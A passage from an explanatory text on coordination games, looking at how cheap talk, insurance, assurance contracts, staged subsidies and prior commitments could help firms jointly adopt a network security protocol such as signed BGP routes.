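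Charness found much more trust than Clark and colleagues did, although Aumann's objection applies to both games. He suggests several reasons, including the written messages and differences between the groups of students. But his players did not believe every message. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate, and only about one in ten of those who promised did so.

The order of decisions mattered most. Senders and receivers became much less reliable when senders had to choose an action before writing the message and everyone knew it. One group of six took the risk after every such message, while another did so only 7 per cent of the time. A trade association that wants its members to announce their plans should therefore ask before they set their budgets. In the stag hunt that language models play in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026),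 a hare hunter also earns more when the partner hunts stag, so Aumann's objection applies there too.

Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, explain why talk helps without assuming that players are perfectly rational. They assume that people reason only a few steps ahead and tell the truth when a lie would gain them nothing. Take the two firms, with one of them sending a message:

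- A firm that reasons one step thinks its partner acts at random. As a sender it sees a 50 per cent chance of adoption, below the 60 it needs, so it defects and says so. As a receiver it believes what it hears.
- A firm that reasons two steps expects its partner to believe the message. It announces that it will adopt, and does.

One-way talk therefore works if the sender reasons at least two steps. If both firms can speak, a firm that reasons only one step may also adopt, because it can hear its partner promise to adopt.

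### Insuring the first movers

The 50,000 networks cannot all talk to one another, and a promise that costs nothing may not persuade a firm to risk 6. Avramopoulos proposes mechanisms that add options without changing the original payoffs, so any firm can ignore them. One, which builds on an earlier proposal by H. Autto, is an insurer that pays adopters back if the others don't follow. For example, a policy might cost 0.5 and refund 7.

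| Payoff to a firm that… | if the other firm adopts | if the other firm defects |
|---|---|---|
| adopts without insurance | 4 | −6 |
| adopts with insurance | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| defects | 0 | 0 |

Adopting with insurance beats defecting whatever the other firm does, so no rational firm defects. If each firm knows this about the other, it can count on the other to adopt, and adopting then yields 4 without insurance and 3.5 with it. Both firms therefore adopt uninsured. Universal defection is no longer an equilibrium, even though the insurer sells no policies and pays no refunds. A firm that still has some doubt about its partner can buy the policy and adopt too.

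The refund must exceed the cost of deployment plus the premium, whereas Avramopoulos describes a refund slightly above the cost alone. With a refund of 6.2, a lone insured adopter would lose 0.3, and universal defection would still be a strict equilibrium.

The proof also assumes that the insurer can pay. If firms think the chance of payment is below 93 per cent, a lone insured adopter expects to lose money, and defecting can again be the best reply. A larger refund makes firms less sensitive to this doubt, but with a refund above 10, an insured firm would do better if its partner did not adopt.

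With ten firms, an insurer must decide what counts as failure when only some of them adopt. Suppose it refunds 7 to every insured adopter with fewer than six other adopters. If six firms adopt and the rest refuse, the insurer pays out 42 after collecting 3 in premiums. Each of the six gets about 6.06, compared with 3.50 if all ten adopted, so insured firms would want the campaign to stall. A better policy covers each adopter's actual loss and premium and leaves it with a profit of 0.5. This reduces the insurer's maximum net loss from 39 to about 13, but requires it to measure the benefits of adoption as well as the costs.

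Ordinary insurers rely on most customers not claiming in the same year. Here, if adoption fails, every policy pays out at once, so a private insurer is unlikely to offer the coverage. A government or a large company that wants the new standard is a more plausible insurer. Avramopoulos concedes that the insurer must commit a potentially significant budget, even if it never spends it.

Two further assumptions are that a third party can measure each firm's cost and check that it adopted. Invoices show what a firm paid for routers, but the weeks its staff spent on the work are easier to exaggerate. A firm that reported a cost of 6 as 12 and received a refund of 13 would earn 6.5 from a failed campaign. If nobody checked for adoption, a firm could buy a policy, do nothing and collect 7 when its partner defected. Adoption of path signing would be fairly easy to check, because a network's neighbours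 can see its signatures.

### Pledges that bind only if enough others sign

Avramopoulos's other mechanism doesn't need a large budget. Each firm may vote for adoption. If every firm does, the votes become binding, and a firm that then fails to adopt pays a penalty at least as large as the cost of adopting. If any firm doesn't vote, none are bound. The payoffs for two firms are as follows.

| Payoff to a firm that… | if the other defects without voting | if the other adopts without voting | if the other votes and adopts only if the vote passes | if the other votes and adopts anyway |
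|---|---|---|---|---|
| defects without voting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| adopts without voting | −6 | 4 | −6 | 4 |
| votes and adopts only if the vote passes | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| votes and adopts anyway | −6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A firm that votes and adopts only if the vote passes never does worse than a firm that defects, and sometimes does better. If firms rule out defection for that reason, voting and adopting whatever the result is never worse than adopting without voting. The remaining strategies all lead to universal adoption.

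Universal defection remains an equilibrium, but only a weak one. If the other firm defects without voting, a firm gets 0 whether or not it votes, so it is indifferent between the two. Avramopoulos argues that firms will drift out of such an equilibrium, because each can start voting at no loss, and once all of them vote, they all gain and have no reason to go back.

The argument depends on votes being free. If a lawyer charges 0.01 to read the contract, universal defection is a strict equilibrium again, but the trap is much weaker because a firm risks 0.01 instead of 6. It should vote if it sees more than a 0.25 per cent chance that every other firm will.

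Even that may be too much to ask of a large group. Suppose a firm thinks every possible number of other voters is equally likely, as a firm at the switching point of a global game does. With ten firms, the chance that all the others vote is one in ten, so the firm's vote is worth 0.4. With 50,000 networks, the vote is worth 0.00008, which is less than the lawyer's fee.

Unanimity also gives every firm a veto. In the running example no firm gains by using it, but a firm whose costs exceeded its benefits would. A firm that likes the protocol could also refuse to sign until the others paid it, and it could demand a large payment because the other nine stand to gain 36 between them. A single firm that forgot to sign would also block the agreement.

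Avramopoulos accepts that unanimity is unrealistic for thousands of players and suggests binding the voters once a large enough subset has voted. For the ten firms, the natural threshold is seven, the critical mass for universal adoption. If each firm independently signs with a probability of 90 per cent, a pledge requiring seven signatures succeeds 99 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for one requiring all ten. Six would be too few, because the pledge could bind six firms to a loss of 0.44 each until a seventh joined.

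Requiring fewer signatures has no downside in the running example, because a firm that stays out gets nothing. When outsiders share the benefit, however, a lower requirement encourages free riding. In the earlier example of three firms that fund a security service, each nets 7 if all contribute, while an outsider nets 8 if the other two pay. If the contract binds once two have signed, a firm that expects the others to sign would rather stay out. If it binds only when all three sign, refusing brings 0 instead of 7. A promoter therefore has to weigh the risk of a veto against the risk of free riding, and both risks depend on the technology.

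Contracts that bind only if enough people sign are called assurance contracts. Avramopoulos points out that the crowdfunding site Kickstarter works similarly, because it collects pledges only if a project reaches its target.

In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, which adds a bonus for people who sign if the contract fails. Suppose a promoter promises 0.1 to each signer if fewer than seven of the ten firms sign. A lone signer now gains 0.1, so universal refusal is no longer an equilibrium, and neither is any other outcome with fewer than seven signatures. The promoter owes no bonuses if the contract succeeds and at most 0.6 if it fails, whereas the insurer could owe as much as 39. The promoter risks less because no firm spends anything before the contract takes effect. Tabarrok designed the contract for public goods, where free riding makes the problem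 harder.

Pledges replace the problem of getting started with the problem of enforcement, because two firms that have signed may still doubt that the other will keep its word. If the penalty for breaking the contract is F, a firm keeps it when it thinks the chance that the other will is above (6 − F)/10. A penalty of 2 lowers this threshold from 0.6 to 0.4, which makes adoption risk-dominant. With a penalty above 6, keeping the contract is the better choice whatever the other firm does. A contract that binds only the other party, like the one Cobben and colleagues showed to language models, gives a firm the same assurance without binding it.

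Avramopoulos thinks international contract law could enforce these commitments, or that networks could slow the traffic of a member that broke its word. But a network that slows a customer's traffic may lose the customer, so the punishment could itself become a collective action problem. A government could impose the same penalty by law, without a vote. Avramopoulos doubts this would work for the Internet, because promoters would have to persuade lawmakers in many countries for every new protocol, and those lawmakers would face a harder coordination problem of their own.

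### Paying some firms to go first

Subsidizing the full cost of adoption for all ten firms would take 60. A promoter can get the same result for about a third of that by paying each firm only what it needs to adopt once the firms before it have adopted.

| Firm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the firms before it | 0 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 4.44 | 5.56 | 6.67 or more |
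| Payment needed to reach a cost of 6 | 6 | 4.89 | 3.78 | 2.67 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 0 |

The payments total 19.33, plus a token amount to make each firm strictly prefer adopting. Firm 1 adopts regardless of what the others do. Firm 2 knows this, so it adopts regardless of what firms 3 to 10 do, and the same reasoning applies to each remaining firm in turn. Universal adoption is therefore the only equilibrium. The firms together gain 40 before subsidies, which is more than the scheme costs.

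Economists call this divide and conquer. Ilya Segal and Eyal Winter each analysed schemes of this type in the early 2000s. Winter showed that an employer who wants to rule out every bad equilibrium may have to reward identical workers unequally. Here firm 1 ends up with 10 and firm 10 with 4, although they do the same thing. This may look unfair, but it gives firms a reason to go first when they would usually rather go second.

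If the firms all decide at once, firm 7 has to follow six steps of reasoning about the others before it trusts them to adopt. It's safer to pay the firms one at a time, so that each can see how many have adopted before it decides. If the cost of adoption is ongoing, the payments have to continue until seven firms have joined, after which adoption is profitable without them.

A promoter who could also charge late firms for joining would spend even less. The seventh through tenth firms would pay up to 9.33 in total, from 0.67 for the seventh to 4 for the tenth, which would reduce the promoter's net cost to 10. Paying every firm 1 would also cost 10, and would lower each firm's cost of adopting to 5, the point below which firms adopt in the global game. The totals match because both schemes depend on the difference between the cost of adoption and the average benefit over every possible number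 of other adopters, from none to nine.

Paying every firm a little over 1 leaves universal defection as a strict equilibrium, so the scheme relies on firms choosing the risk-dominant outcome. In one of Dal Bó and colleagues' games, most players ended up not choosing it. The unequal payments don't require a theory of which equilibrium firms will choose, but the promoter needs to know each firm's costs and benefits. If it underestimates firm 3's cost, the chain may stop there.

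Someone must also have a reason to pay. The owner of a new payment network can recover the 19.33 from later fees, but nobody owns BGP. Public money can fill the gap when there is no owner. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* cites a study from Pakistan in which a subsidy for mechanised cutting in a cluster of producers lowered the cost of moving early and so encouraged adoption, particularly when neighbouring firms adopted together.

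### Commitments in evolving populations

Pledges might also spread by imitation, without a promoter. In *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020) modelled firms that can propose an agreement before choosing a technology. The proposer pays to arrange the agreement, and a firm that accepts and then breaks it pays compensation. Firms copy those that earn more and occasionally switch strategies at random.

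In the paper's game, which is not a stag hunt, two firms in one market choose between a high-benefit and a low-benefit technology. If both choose the same one, competition leaves each with only part of the benefit. These are the payoffs for two sets of numbers from the paper, with half of the benefit lost to competition.

| Payoff to a firm that chooses… | Example 1: other chooses high | Example 1: other chooses low | Example 2: other chooses high | Example 2: other chooses low |
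|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In example 1, the high technology is the better choice whatever the other firm does. In example 2, each firm wants to choose differently from the other. No other numbers would produce a stag hunt either, because the model assumes that a firm always does worse when the other copies it, while in a stag hunt an adopter does better when the other adopts too. If both firms used the low technology, each would gain by switching alone, so the model has no equivalent of stable universal defection.

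In this model, commitments help firms agree on how to split a market. In example 1, two firms that choose differently earn 6 between them, compared with 4 if both choose the high technology, but neither wants to be the one that earns only 1. An agreement in which the high firm compensates the low one lets them share the 6. Ogbo and colleagues find that firms that propose such agreements do well when competition is fierce and agreements are cheap to arrange. If arranging one costs 1, proposers do well as long as a firm keeps less than about 58 per cent of its benefit when both choose the same technology. Commitments were of no use in a five-firm version of the game where all five could use the high technology without competing.

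*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* adds an institution with a fixed budget for rewards or penalties. It can spend part of the budget on rewarding firms for joining an agreement and the rest on making them comply. Rewards did not always work better than punishment in the paper's examples, although it concludes that they consistently do. In example 2, rewards had an advantage of up to 31 percentage points, but in example 1 punishment usually did slightly better when the institution divided its budget between joining and complying. "Coordination" in these figures means that firms chose different technologies, so neither result shows how a government could promote a shared standard.

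Prior agreements carry over to a stag hunt and should work better there. Suppose 100 firms deal with one another in pairs and can decide separately for each partner. A firm of a new type offers every partner a pact to adopt together, and defects with those that refuse. If it is the only firm of its type, it gets 0, like everyone else, instead of the −6 that a lone adopter gets. When two such firms meet, each earns 4 minus its share of the cost of arranging the pact. So once one firm starts offering pacts by mistake, every other firm gains by offering them too. Leaving universal defection then takes one mistake, compared with 61 in the model without pacts. Nearly all the firms would have to make a mistake at once to bring it back.

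This calculation assumes that a firm that breaks a pact fully compensates its partner, and that a firm can adopt for some partners and not for others. The second assumption is realistic for two companies that agree to exchange encrypted files. But a network that must replace its routers before it can sign any routes pays most of the cost once, however many partners it has, and needs a pact with many of them at the same time.
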